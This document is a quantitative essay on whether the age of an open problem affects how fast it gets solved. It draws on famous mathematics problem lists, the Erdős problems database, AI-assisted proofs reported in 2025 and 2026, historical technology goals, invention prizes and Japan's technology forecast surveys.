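The earlier rise is no firmer, because it depends on which date is used for Hilbert's 21st problem. The problem asks whether certain differential equations exist with prescribed behaviour around their singular points. Josip Plemelj answered yes for one version in 1908, and Andrei Bolibrukh showed in 1989 that the answer to a stricter version is no. The table uses 1989. If it used 1908, the strict rates for the two halves of the century would be 0.56% and 0.59%, and the rise would almost disappear.

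The list doesn't show which forecast is better either. Of the problems still open at age 50, the median Lindy rule predicts that half will be solved by age 100, and a constant hazard rate of 0.01 per year predicts 39%. The actual figure is 29% on the strict count and 50% on the generous one. The ages are also doubtful, because they are counted from the publication of Hilbert's list rather than from when each problem was first posed. The Riemann hypothesis, for instance, was already 41 years old in 1900.

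Because the problems all start in the same year, the enormous growth of the mathematics profession after 1950 may also have hidden a decline in the solution rate as the problems aged. The low rate since 2000 could mean that the remaining problems were the hardest, or that mathematicians had turned to other questions.

### Smale's problems

Smale's list allows a similar comparison over a much shorter time. Two of the 18 problems, on a model of market prices and on the limits of intelligence, are too open-ended to score. Mathematicians had fully solved three of the other 16 by the end of 2024. Warwick Tucker showed in 2002 that the Lorenz equations, a simple model of chaotic weather, have a strange attractor. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2003. The other solved problem asked for a method that solves systems of polynomial equations quickly on average. In 2008, Carlos Beltrán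 and Luis Miguel Pardo found one that relies on random choices, and Pierre Lairez removed the randomness in 2016.

If the third problem is counted as solved in 2016, mathematicians solved 2 of 16 problems between 1998 and 2010 and 1 of 14 between 2011 and 2024, so the hazard rate fell from about 1.0% to 0.5% per year. If it is counted as solved in 2008, they solved 3 of 16 in the first period and none of 13 in the second. The rate fell either way, but three solutions are far too few to establish a decline. If the hazard rate were constant, all three solutions would fall in the first period about one time in eight.

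In 2026, AI-assisted work settled the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, both on Smale's list. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that such work also disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. Extrapolating the decline up to 2024 would have given a badly wrong forecast for the next two years.

### Differences between lists

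The rate at which problems are solved differs much more between lists than it changes over time within any list. In 1982 the geometer William Thurston published 24 questions about three-dimensional spaces and related groups, and mathematicians had answered 22 of them by 2012. Edmund Landau listed four problems about prime numbers in 1912, and all of them were still open in 2024. The last column below gives the constant hazard rate that would leave the observed share of problems open.

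| List | Problems | Solved | Equivalent hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurston, 1982 | 24 | 22 by 2012 | 8.3% |
| Smale, 1998 | 16 | 3 by 2024 | 0.8% |
| Hilbert, 1900 | 21 | 9 to 14 by 2024 | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| Landau, 1912 | 4 | 0 by 2024 | 0% |

Variation like this between families of problems would produce a Lindy pattern through sorting. If someone pooled Thurston's questions with Landau's and followed them all from the same starting date, the pooled hazard rate would fall from 7.1% to 2.8% over 30 years, even if each list's rate stayed constant.

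The comparison has its own selection bias, because it uses lists that people still talk about. Thurston's may be famous partly because mathematicians answered so many of its questions, and a list of problems that nobody could make progress on may have been forgotten. But it would take many forgotten lists to account for a tenfold difference, and Smale's and Thurston's lists were well known from the start.

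### Better lists for testing age

The Scottish Book is one of two collections whose problems do not all share a single starting date. It was a notebook in which Stefan Banach, Stanisław Ulam and other mathematicians in Lwów wrote down problems between 1935 and 1941. Many entries are dated, and some include an answer added soon afterwards, so the book preserves the quickly solved problems that most lists miss. Other problems stayed open much longer. Stanisław Mazur offered a live goose for the solution of a problem he entered in 1936, and Per Enflo collected it in 1972. But all the entries date from the same six or seven years, so the problems still open on any later date differ little in age.

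The Kourovka Notebook, a collection of unsolved problems in group theory, is more promising. It first appeared in 1965, and its editors have added problems in many editions since. Each problem's number includes the edition in which it first appeared, so its listing date is easy to find. There are also published records of solutions. *The group theory problems of the Kourovka Notebook* (Merzlyakov, 1982) reports on progress between two symposiums, and *Solved problems in the Kourovka Notebook* (Mazurov, 1991) surveys the problems solved by then.

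An analyst could use these records to compare problems from early and late editions over the same calendar years, when mathematicians had the same tools for both. Differences in subject are less of a worry because all the problems belong to one field, but the editors' standards may have changed.

A hundred problems would probably be enough to detect a full Lindy pattern. Suppose that in 2005 the notebook had 50 open problems listed ten years earlier and another 50 listed 40 years earlier. Over the next decade, the median Lindy rule predicts 25 solutions in the younger group and 10 in the older one, while a constant hazard rate predicts the same number in each. Chance would typically shift the gap between the groups by four to five solutions, much less than the 15 that the Lindy rule predicts.

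## What did AI systems do to resolution rates in 2025 and 2026?

In 2026, AI systems began solving hard open problems much faster than mathematicians had before. On one fixed list of problems, the rate was about a hundred times as high. Forecasts based on how long problems had been open did not predict this, whatever they assumed about the effect of age. But nobody seems to have checked whether AI systems solved old problems less often than newer ones, which a test of the Lindy view would require.

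### Counts with a denominator

A resolution rate can be calculated from a fixed list of problems, but not from announcements of AI solutions, which usually leave out the failures. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects more than 1,200 of them. In August 2026 Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems then listed as open, the ones that looked hardest and most interesting. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set the standard that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. An AI system gets credit only if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

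By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a web page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the list. At Hisano and Sornette's hazard rate of 0.01 per year, we would expect about 0.2 solutions in three months. Solving a quarter of the list in that time corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.15 per year, or an average wait of ten months.

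The 17 solutions were not independent, because many arrived together when OpenAI published a large batch of proofs in October. They probably count as only a handful of independent events, but that is still far more than 0.2.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers, which fall into 372 groups of results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems to an internal model, so about 9% led to a result. Of the 372 groups, 63% (about 234) are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems posed. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, too few to change these percentages much. At a hazard rate of 0.01 per year, mathematicians would solve about 40 of 4,000 problems in a year.

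Earlier attempts had much lower success rates. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes two by Google DeepMind. In January 2026 a team ran its model on 700 Erdős problems listed as open and found four new solutions and nine forgotten ones. In May another team's system resolved 9 of 353 problems stated in formal logic. Adamczewski and Bloom ran their own test, giving five models one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra's total rose to five.

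| Attempt in 2026 | Problems tried | New solutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, repeated attempts | 68 | 5 | 7% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable because the problems differ in difficulty and subject. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that the nine solutions from May unambiguously cover only four whole problems. Still, the success rate rose even as the problems got harder, at least in Bloom's selection.

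### What the Erdős database can and can't show

The full database is larger but harder to interpret. *Erdős problems in the AI era* (Willems, 2026) counts 576 of 1,221 problems as resolved on 17 October 2026, or 47.2%. In the first snapshot the share was 35.5%, which works out at about 350 of 990 problems. Bloom's list had reached roughly 990 problems by August 2025.

The extra 224 resolved problems don't give a hazard rate, because contributors added about 230 problems between the two snapshots, and some of these may already have had solutions when they were added. The number still open rose only slightly, from about 640 to 645.

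The number of solved problems in the database was also rising quickly before AI contributed much. Quanta Magazine reports that 111 problems went from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, or about 67 a year. That is at least a tenth of the open problems per year, ten times the rate in the historical studies. The rate is high partly because some of these problems already had solutions that nobody had connected to the list.

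AI systems then became very good at finding such solutions. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, AI tools helped reclassify about 100 problems as solved after October 2025, mostly through literature searches. At Christmas 2025 two young enthusiasts announced an AI solution to problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

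Dating these solutions to 2025 or 2026 would overstate the surge and understate the hazard rate in earlier decades. Problem 333, for example, should be dated to 1977. Even careful counts change as people find earlier work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports DeepMind's January result as five new solutions and eight old ones, while Quanta Magazine reports four and nine, possibly because one solution changed category.

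Delays in updating the database have the opposite effect. It listed 565 resolved problems in August 2026 and 576 on 17 October, an increase of only 11, but it was almost certainly behind. OpenAI had published its large batch on 6 October, and Epoch AI counted 17 solutions by 29 October among Bloom's 68 conjectures alone. Willems warns that the database's dates record when entries were updated, and that a Lean proof can appear there before anyone changes the problem's status. The database would give a hazard rate of about 8% per year for the surge over those weeks, less than a tenth of the rate on Bloom's list.

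### The famous problems

Several of the best-known open problems in mathematics were also solved in 2026. The last column of this table shows the chance that the median Lindy rule would have given each problem, at the start of 2026, of being solved that year.

| Problem | Posed | Age | Outcome | Lindy chance for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 167 | proved | 0.6% |
| Erdős problem 1 | 1931 | 95 | disproved | 1.1% |
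| Navier–Stokes problem | 1934 | 92 | settled | 1.1% |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | 1939 | 87 | disproved | 1.1% |
| Unit distance conjecture | 1946 | 80 | disproved | 1.3% |
| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | 47 | proved | 2.1% |

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, with the company's Claude models. He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. In July, Alpöge and Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which said that a polynomial map that passes a certain test for being reversible near every point must be reversible everywhere. On 23 November,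 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP.

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents settled it in September after 88 hours, building on earlier human research. The problem's age depends on the starting date. Jean Leray raised the question in 1934, but the precise version that carries a million-dollar prize dates from 2000. Counting from 2000, the problem was 26 years old and the Lindy chance was about 4%.

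A constant hazard rate of 0.01 gives each problem a 1% chance of being solved, so these solutions were about equally unlikely under both views of age. Multiplying the six chances together would be wrong, because the problems were listed only because they were solved. Under either view, we would expect several solutions in an ordinary year among a few hundred well-known problems. The list also doesn't show that AI systems did especially well on old problems, because famous problems tend to be old, and a solution to a problem posed as recently as 2019 rarely makes the news.

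### Were old problems solved less often?

Comparing old and young problems requires the ages of both the problems that AI systems solved and the ones they failed to solve. None of the published counts seems to sort both groups by age.

The nearest thing to a measured resolution rate comes from *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026), a survey that used an AI model to read 32,944 mathematics preprints posted between March and August 2026. In 1,712 of them, the authors disclosed that AI had done substantive mathematical work. Those papers contain 717 records of named open problems, and their authors describe 510 of these (71%) as fully resolved.

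Only 329 of the 717 records give the year the problem was posed. Of these problems, 68 were posed before 1990 and 36 in 2026. Jin and colleagues list the 50 oldest resolved problems, the most recent of which dates from 1989. So at least 50 of the 68 problems from before 1990 (74%) have been resolved, a slightly higher share than for all 717 records.

However, we can infer almost nothing about hazard rates from this similarity, because someone who tries an AI system on a conjecture from 1950 and gets nowhere usually doesn't write a paper about it. If AI systems failed ten times as often on old problems as on new ones, there would be fewer papers about old problems, but most of those papers would still report success.

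Some entries were not open problems. The oldest, dated 1913, is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. The Grothendieck vanishing theorem, also on the list, has been a standard result for decades. The papers on these two theorems presumably translated known proofs into Lean. The sum-product conjecture for real numbers appears twice because two papers discuss its disproof.

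Bloom's website records the history of each problem on his list, so one could compare their ages, but the evidence would be weak. Erdős died in 1996, so the problems he posed are all at least 30 years old, and the oldest dates from 1931. Suppose half of the 68 conjectures were 40 years old and half were 70. Under the median Lindy rule, with every hazard rate scaled up to give 17 solutions in total, about 10 or 11 would come from the younger half and 6 or 7 from the older half. If age made no difference, each half would supply 8 or 9. Chance would typically shift the gap between the halves by almost four solutions, about as much as the gap the Lindy rule predicts.

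OpenAI's 4,000 problems would make a far better test. If half were 25 years old and half were 75, the same calculation predicts about 174 full solutions in the younger half and 60 in the older, compared with 117 in each if age were irrelevant. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it has published statistics on how many problems it attempted, but the comparison would also require the names and dates of the roughly 3,600 problems that led to no result.

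### Old problems that few people had tried

Even with those dates, a comparison by age could mislead, because an old problem isn't necessarily one that many people have worked on. Suppose two conjectures date from 1975, and mathematicians have spent 1,000 researcher-years on one and five on the other. If an AI system solved the second in 2026, the solution would look like evidence that 51 years of failure don't matter, even though mathematicians had hardly worked on the problem.

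Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems solved early on by AI were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular, and that the solutions slightly modified well-known techniques. Open problems in specialised fields can also have received little attention. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a mathematician's joke that when AI solves a problem in one's own field, it has merely beaten Dan, the only person to have seriously tried in the last decade.

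Neglect can even make old problems look easier than young ones. Suppose AI systems solve 10% of neglected problems and 2% of heavily studied ones within a year, regardless of age. If 80 of 100 old problems are neglected but only 20 of 100 young ones are, AI systems will solve about eight of the old problems and four of the young ones. An analyst who knew only the dates would conclude that problems get easier with age.

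The same arithmetic produces a false Lindy pattern when the mix of problems is different. If the old problems on a list are mostly famous and the young ones come from obscure papers, AI systems will solve more of the young ones. Recording how much effort people have put into each problem would help in both cases, though *From Solvers to Research* rightly cautions that obscurity differs from difficulty. A neglected problem may prove very hard once somebody tries it.

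Heavy past effort didn't keep problems from being solved in 2026. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), Bloom recalls posting a list of ten favourite Erdős problems in April, partly to correct the impression that they had all stayed open only because nobody had tried them. A month later an OpenAI model disproved one of the ten, the unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most of the 68 conjectures on the FrontierMath list had also received much attention over several decades, and a quarter of them were resolved within three months.

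### Three explanations of the surge

The totals so far are compatible with at least three explanations:

- The arrival of more capable models was a shock tied to the calendar date, and it multiplied the hazard rate of every open problem by about the same factor.
- AI systems have been sorting the problems very quickly. They solved the easy ones first, and the rate will drop now that mostly hard ones remain.
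- Every problem has a constant hazard rate per unit of effort, and AI multiplied the effort. On a clock that counts computation spent, nothing unusual happened.

Epoch AI's repeated attempts help separate them. An AI system can start the same problem from scratch many times, which gives the kind of repeated record that Proschan had for air conditioners. GPT-6 Astra disproved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and proved another in all four. It disproved Erdős problem 1 in two attempts out of four, and proved two further conjectures in one attempt out of three. It also made 172 complete attempts on 56 other conjectures, none of which succeeded.

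If every conjecture had the same chance of being solved per attempt, that chance would be 14 in 192, or about 7%. The chance of six successes in a row on one conjecture would then be about one in seven million. Budgets varied between attempts, but not nearly enough to explain such a difference. So for a given AI system, hazard rates differ enormously between hard conjectures, which is the condition that sorting requires.

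The cost of these attempts is also evidence against a uniform hazard rate per unit of effort. Astra solved two conjectures in the original run, which cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI's total spending was more than $220,000, eleven times as much. If every conjecture had the same constant hazard rate per dollar, that spending should have produced about 19 solutions, but Astra solved only five. Constant rates that differ between conjectures would fit, but that is still sorting, with the easier conjectures tending to be solved first as spending rises rather than as time passes.

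Whether one model solved a conjecture did not predict whether the next would. Of the 17 conjectures solved by 29 October, at least 12 were ones Astra had failed to solve. Only seven of the conjectures that Astra never solved had received fewer than two complete attempts, so at least five of the 12 had withstood two or more. Someone counting failed attempts would have grown more pessimistic about these conjectures with each one.

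Greater spending per problem probably wasn't the main reason the problems were solved. OpenAI says its average October result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Astra's successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384. For a similar price, the newer model seems to have solved problems that the older one couldn't, as one would expect from a shock tied to the calendar date.

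New attention to old problems also contributed. In August OpenAI announced ten results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at about $2,000. thezvi reports that Alpöge then gave the same problems to Claude Fable, an existing model, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and had solutions to five of them within a day. So the hazard rate for those five had probably been high for a while, but nobody had asked a model to solve them. However, Alpöge already knew that the problems were solvable, which someone choosing among thousands of open problems would not know.

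The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis took much more effort than OpenAI's October results. According to a comparison relayed by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with Claude, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt.

The best explanation is therefore that each new generation of models raises many hazard rates at once, though by very different factors, and then quickly solves the problems within its reach. How quickly depends on how much effort people put in. If so, the surge is strong evidence that resolution rates can change abruptly with the calendar date and that problems differ widely in difficulty, but it is not evidence that any problem gets harder or easier simply by ageing.

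### What later counts would show

At the end of October 2026, 51 conjectures on Bloom's list were still open. The table shows how many of them should be solved, by people or AI systems, over the following year under simple versions of the three explanations. The sorting row assumes that only 20 of the original 68 conjectures were within reach and that the rest have a hazard rate of 0.01 per year.

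| Explanation | Solved in the first three months | Solved in the next nine months | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock that raised every hazard rate equally and then stopped | 13 | 22 | 16 |
| Fast sorting | 3 | 1 | 47 |
| Constant hazard per unit of effort, effort doubling every three months | 22 | 29 | 0 |
| Constant hazard per unit of effort, effort halving every three months | 7 | 5 | 39 |

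Rapid progress in the first three months would rule out the simple sorting model, but a slowdown would be ambiguous. If laboratories moved their computers to other work, they would solve fewer problems even if none had become harder. If effort stayed level, the effort explanation would predict the same counts as the one-off shock.

Spending records would resolve some of this. With an unchanged model, a steady cost per solution would support a constant hazard rate per unit of effort, while a rising cost would indicate sorting. If the cost on the same remaining problems fell each time a new model appeared, that would indicate further shocks tied to the date. A shock that multiplied every hazard rate by the same factor wouldn't distort a comparison of old and young problems. In that case, the surge could supply many more solutions for testing the Lindy view, if someone also recorded the failures.

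Laboratories currently have little reason to report their failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom cite Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures, and OpenAI chose its ten August results after it knew which attempts had worked. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged at the time that the company had tried other major problems without success and had not spent much on each. The success rate in an early public database of attempts on Erdős problems was only 1% to 2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*.

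Human effort is changing too. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine there was no point in trying once AI had started to solve them. If other mathematicians also stop trying, the problems that AI systems can't solve may stay open longer partly because fewer people are working on them. This would look like a Lindy effect in a record that contains only dates.

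## Do engineering goals and forecast technologies show the same pattern?

Records of engineering goals mostly can't show whether people reach old goals at a lower rate than new ones. The best evidence comes from 644 technologies that Japanese experts forecast in 1971 and later panels scored twice. The hazard rate fell from about 3.7% per year in the first two decades to about 2.6% in the next five years, but stricter scoring in the second round could easily explain the drop.

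### Vague starts and debatable finishes

A conjecture usually has a date when somebody wrote it down, and a proof settles it. Few technologies have such a clear start or end. Depending on the definition, people achieved flight with balloons in 1783, with the Wright brothers' airplane in 1903, or with regular airlines some years later. The starting date could be the Wrights' first experiments in 1899 or the earliest recorded attempts to glide, many centuries before. The resolution time can therefore be anything from four years to more than a thousand.

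Engineers also abandon goals without leaving a record. An unsolved conjecture stays in the literature, but a company that gives up on a machine rarely publishes a notice, and historians write mostly about machines that worked. A goal can also become pointless because a rival product meets the same need. The chance that anyone reaches it then drops to nearly zero, even though it has become no harder. Conjectures can go out of fashion, but nothing can replace a proof in quite the way a rival product can replace a machine.

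### Davidson's achieved technologies

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* examines how long ambitious research efforts take when a serious scientific field pursues them. It cites 11 successes with a median duration of 75 years. The supplement, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, describes them in ten entries and gives a mean of 78 years. Counting the DNA entry twice, once for each of its end points, reproduces both figures.

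| Development | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics, up to the Standard Model | 1895 | 1970 | 75 |
| Nuclear physics, up to the atom bomb | 1930 | 1945 | 15 |
| Chemical elements, from Lavoisier's list to the periodic table | 1789 | 1871 | 82 |
| DNA, up to its relationship with RNA and proteins | 1927 | 1957 | 30 |
| DNA, up to cutting and pasting genes in living cells | 1927 | 2020 | 93 |
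| Antibiotics, up to most of today's classes | 1900 | 1962 | 62 |
| Powered flight, up to the Moon landing and the jumbo jet | 1900 | 1969 | 69 |
| Digital computers, up to three billion internet users | 1945 | 2015 | 70 |
| Solar panels, up to 2.6% of the world's electricity | 1881 | 2017 | 136 |
| Electrification of the United States and Britain | 1880 | 1960 | 80 |
| Steam engines, up to 80% of American power | 1712 | 1860 | 148 |

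Hardly any of these rows describes a goal that someone set at the start and reached at the end. Nobody in 1895 was trying to build the Standard Model, since physicists didn't yet know that electrons existed. The solar and steam rows begin with a working device and measure how long that device took to spread. If the row for flight ended with the first powered aeroplane, it would span three years instead of 69.

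The durations are also too similar for a memoryless process. Their standard deviation is about 39 years, half the mean, whereas the two would be equal for an exponential distribution. The matching Weibull curve has a shape parameter of about 2, which would mean the hazard rate rises steeply with age. The standard error is about 0.5 by the formula used earlier for complete samples, so the list would seem to reject both a constant hazard rate and the Lindy view. But the choice of examples probably explains this result. Davidson was illustrating how much research can achieve in several decades, so he had no reason to include an invention that took two years, and he could not include a goal that nobody has reached.

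Davidson gives this last warning himself. He picked the examples because they had succeeded, and he left out many failed efforts. The 11 successes took 860 years in total, which gives a hazard rate (the estimated yearly chance of success) of 11/860, or 1.3%. Adding five goals that researchers pursued for a century each without success lowers the rate to 11/1,360, or 0.8%. Adding 17 such failures instead of five lowers it to 0.4%, a third of the original figure. Davidson divided his conservative estimate for AGI by three to allow for this bias, which assumes that about 11 out of 28 comparable efforts succeed within a century or so. That assumption may be reasonable, but nobody has counted the failures.

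### Boyle's wishes

A list of goals written before anyone knew which ones would be achieved would include the failures. In the 1660s the chemist Robert Boyle wrote down 24 things he hoped science would achieve. The Royal Society (2010) published the full list, which runs from "The Prolongation of Life" to varnishes that give off perfume when rubbed. Boyle also wanted light and extremely hard armour, an unsinkable ship, malleable glass, the transmutation of metals and a reliable way to find longitude.

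Even this list has an uncertain starting date. Ferlier (2018) explains that Boyle largely copied it from the wishes Francis Bacon had attached to one of his own books. Bacon died in 1626, so many of the goals were more than three decades old when Boyle wrote them down.

It is even less clear whether and when each wish was fulfilled. The Royal Society's *Robert Boyle’s astonishing scientific wishlist* (2010) describes about eight of the 24 as realized, including flight, organ transplants, Kevlar armour and drugs for pain and sleep. It counts modern healthcare as the prolongation of life, though Boyle may have meant something closer to living for centuries. It also credits satellite navigation with solving the longitude problem, which John Harrison's sea clock had solved more than two centuries earlier, on a test voyage in 1761 and 1762.

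Eight successes in about 345 years would imply a constant hazard rate of 0.12% per year. A more generous judge who counted 16 successes would get 0.32%.

Five of the wishes have reasonably clear dates, but the result of a test of age depends heavily on what counts as achieving them. If we date longitude to Harrison's clock in 1761, flight to the aeroplane in 1903, long stays under water to the aqualung in 1943, and the other two wishes to the first successful kidney transplant in 1954 and Kevlar in 1965, one success falls before 1900 and four after. The hazard rate of the whole list then rises about tenfold, from 0.02% to 0.18% per year. If we instead count balloons as flight and the diving suits of the 1830s as staying under water, the rate rises only from 0.06% to 0.09%.

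Either way, the rate did not fall, contrary to the Lindy view. But the wishes all have the same starting date, so growth in the number of researchers could be hiding a decline, as with Hilbert's problems.

### Prizes and the lag from invention to use

Ferlier also describes a second, more practical list among Boyle's papers, with requests for inventors' prizes, public money for promising experiments and rewards for "Approximations". Prizes for specified inventions have since become common, and they can be dated much more reliably than most technologies because a sponsor announces the goal, writes down the rules and decides who has won. Here are nine well-known ones.

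| Prize and goal | Offered | Outcome | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orteig, nonstop flight between New York and Paris | 1919 | won 1927 | 8 |
| Kremer, human-powered flight in a figure of eight | 1959 | won 1977 | 18 |
| Fredkin, computer that beats the world chess champion | 1980 | won 1997 | 17 |
| Sikorsky, human-powered helicopter | 1980 | won 2013 | 33 |
| Ansari X, private crewed spaceflight | 1996 | won 2004 | 8 |
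| America's Space Prize, private crewed flight into orbit | 2004 | expired 2010 | 6+ |
| Archon X, fast and cheap genome sequencing | 2006 | cancelled 2013 | 7+ |
| Google Lunar X, private Moon rover | 2007 | expired 2018 | 11+ |
| Virgin Earth, removal of greenhouse gases | 2007 | closed 2019 | 12+ |

The five prizes that were won give a rate of 5 wins in 84 prize-years, or 6.0% per year. Including the unclaimed prizes lowers the rate to 5 in 120, or 4.2%. The rate was 2.5% during the first ten years of a prize and 7.3% afterwards, but these figures are based on two and three wins, so they provide almost no evidence about the effect of age. The sample is also limited to nine prizes that people remember.

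Sponsors withdraw prizes for different reasons, which causes a further problem. The genome prize's organisers cancelled it because companies were already making sequencing cheaper without it. The lunar prize expired because no team could launch in time, yet a commercial lander reached the Moon in 2024. The genome goal was probably closer than average when its prize ended, and the others may have been further away, so standard survival methods don't strictly apply. An analyst could avoid this by following each goal after its prize ended, but would then lose the sponsor's ruling on whether someone had reached it.

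Studies of the lag between an invention and its first commercial use have larger samples. In 1962 the economist John Enos compiled lags for 46 inventions. They averaged a little over a decade and ranged from one year for Freon refrigerants to 79 years for the fluorescent lamp. However, all 46 inventions reached the market, so a hazard rate can't be calculated without data on those that were still waiting. The longest waits are also under-represented, as they are among solved conjectures. Reviewers suggested that Davidson use such lags as another comparison for AGI, but these lags would underestimate the wait because they exclude inventions that never sold.

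### Japan's forecast technologies

Japan has run a national survey of future technology about every five years since 1971. Experts estimate when each of several hundred developments, or "topics", will happen. The surveys use the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) later took over the surveys and began asking panels to check the old lists of topics. These lists are the closest engineering equivalent of the fixed lists of mathematics problems, and they are far longer.

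The published success rates need some adjustment first. According to NISTEP's *The 5th Technology Forecast Survey*, 64% of the assessed topics from 1971 had come at least partly true by about 1991. But the panels assessed only 530 of the 644 topics, leaving out those with forecast dates still in the future unless they had already happened. NISTEP's *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (1997) also reports 64% for 1996, but of 588 assessed topics, so the number of successes had risen from about 339 to 376.

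Dividing by the full list removes this distortion and changes the ranking of subjects. On the second survey's list, from 1976, space technology has a success rate of 53% across all 32 of its topics, but 94% when the 14 topics the panels left out are excluded.

| | 1971 list, scored about 1991 | 1971 list, scored 1996 | 1976 list, scored 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics on the full list | 644 | 644 | 656 |
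| At least partly realized | about 339 (53%) | 376 (58%) | 346 (53%) |
| Fully realized | about 148 (23%) | 151 (23%) | 114 (17%) |

After 20 years, 53% of the topics on each list had been at least partly realized. For the 1971 list, this corresponds to a hazard rate of 3.7% per year. Of its roughly 305 topics still open in 1991, 37 were at least partly realized in the next five years, a rate of 2.6% per year.

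If the hazard rate had stayed at 3.7%, we would expect about 52 successes in those five years instead of 37. Chance would typically shift this number by about seven, so the gap is about two standard errors. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Institute for Future Engineering, a Tokyo research institute that works on the surveys, dates the first scoring to 1989 rather than 1991. If that is right, the decline is steeper.

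Possible inconsistency in how the panels judged topics is a bigger worry. The number of topics they called fully realized rose by about 148 in the first 20 years but by only about three in the next five. The 1996 panels were probably stricter and downgraded some earlier successes, since it is hard to believe that Japanese and foreign engineers completed so little between 1991 and 1996. Changing the verdict on 15 of the 644 topics would remove the decline in the broader count.

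Many topics left plenty of room for such changes. One topic from 1971 covered external fertilization, growth of an embryo outside the body, or an artificial womb. NISTEP counts it as realized early, because the experts had forecast it for 2001 or later and the first test-tube baby was born in 1978. But nobody had built an artificial womb that could replace pregnancy. NISTEP's rules let a panel call a topic partly realized if some of its parts had happened, or if its wording was too vague for a definite ruling.

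### Do forecast dates explain the decline?

The experts' forecast dates in the surveys serve as ratings of each item's difficulty, made before anyone knew the outcome. Lists of conjectures have no such ratings. The last column below gives the constant hazard rate that would produce each group's record over the 25 years from 1971 to 1996.

| Forecast date | Topics | At least partly realized by 1996 | Equivalent hazard rate per year |
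|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 29 | 86% | 7.9% |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 76% | 5.7% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 59% | 3.6% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 35% | 1.7% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 26% | 1.2% |
| 2001 or later | 37 | 22% | 1.0% |

The experts knew something about which developments would be difficult, although their dates were too early on the whole. Their pessimism also had some value. Of the 72 topics that at least 30% of respondents said would never happen, only 19% had come at least partly true by 1996.

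Differences this large guarantee some sorting. If each group kept its own constant hazard rate, the average for the topics still open would fall from 3.9% at the start to 3.1% after 25 years. The real fall seems to have been larger. To compare the explanations, we can fit each of three curves to the 1996 total and calculate how many topics should have been open in 1991:

- One constant hazard rate for every topic gives 319.
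- A separate constant rate for each forecast group gives 314.
- A strong Lindy pattern, with a hazard rate of 1/(18 + t) at age t, gives 303.

The panels' count implies about 305 topics. The Lindy curve fits best, but all three predictions are within 16 topics of one another, and a modest change in marking could move the count by that much. Differences in difficulty within each forecast group would also bring the second prediction closer to the third. Still, this is the only technology record with enough successes and two scoring dates, and it weakly favours a falling hazard rate.

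### The topics that stay open

Panels scored the first five lists again for the ninth survey, when the lists were roughly 20 to 40 years old. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% of the topics had come at least partly true. More topics fully come true as the years pass, but the 30% that haven't come even partly true doesn't seem to shrink. Yokoo infers that these topics are either impossible within a few decades or no longer worth pursuing.

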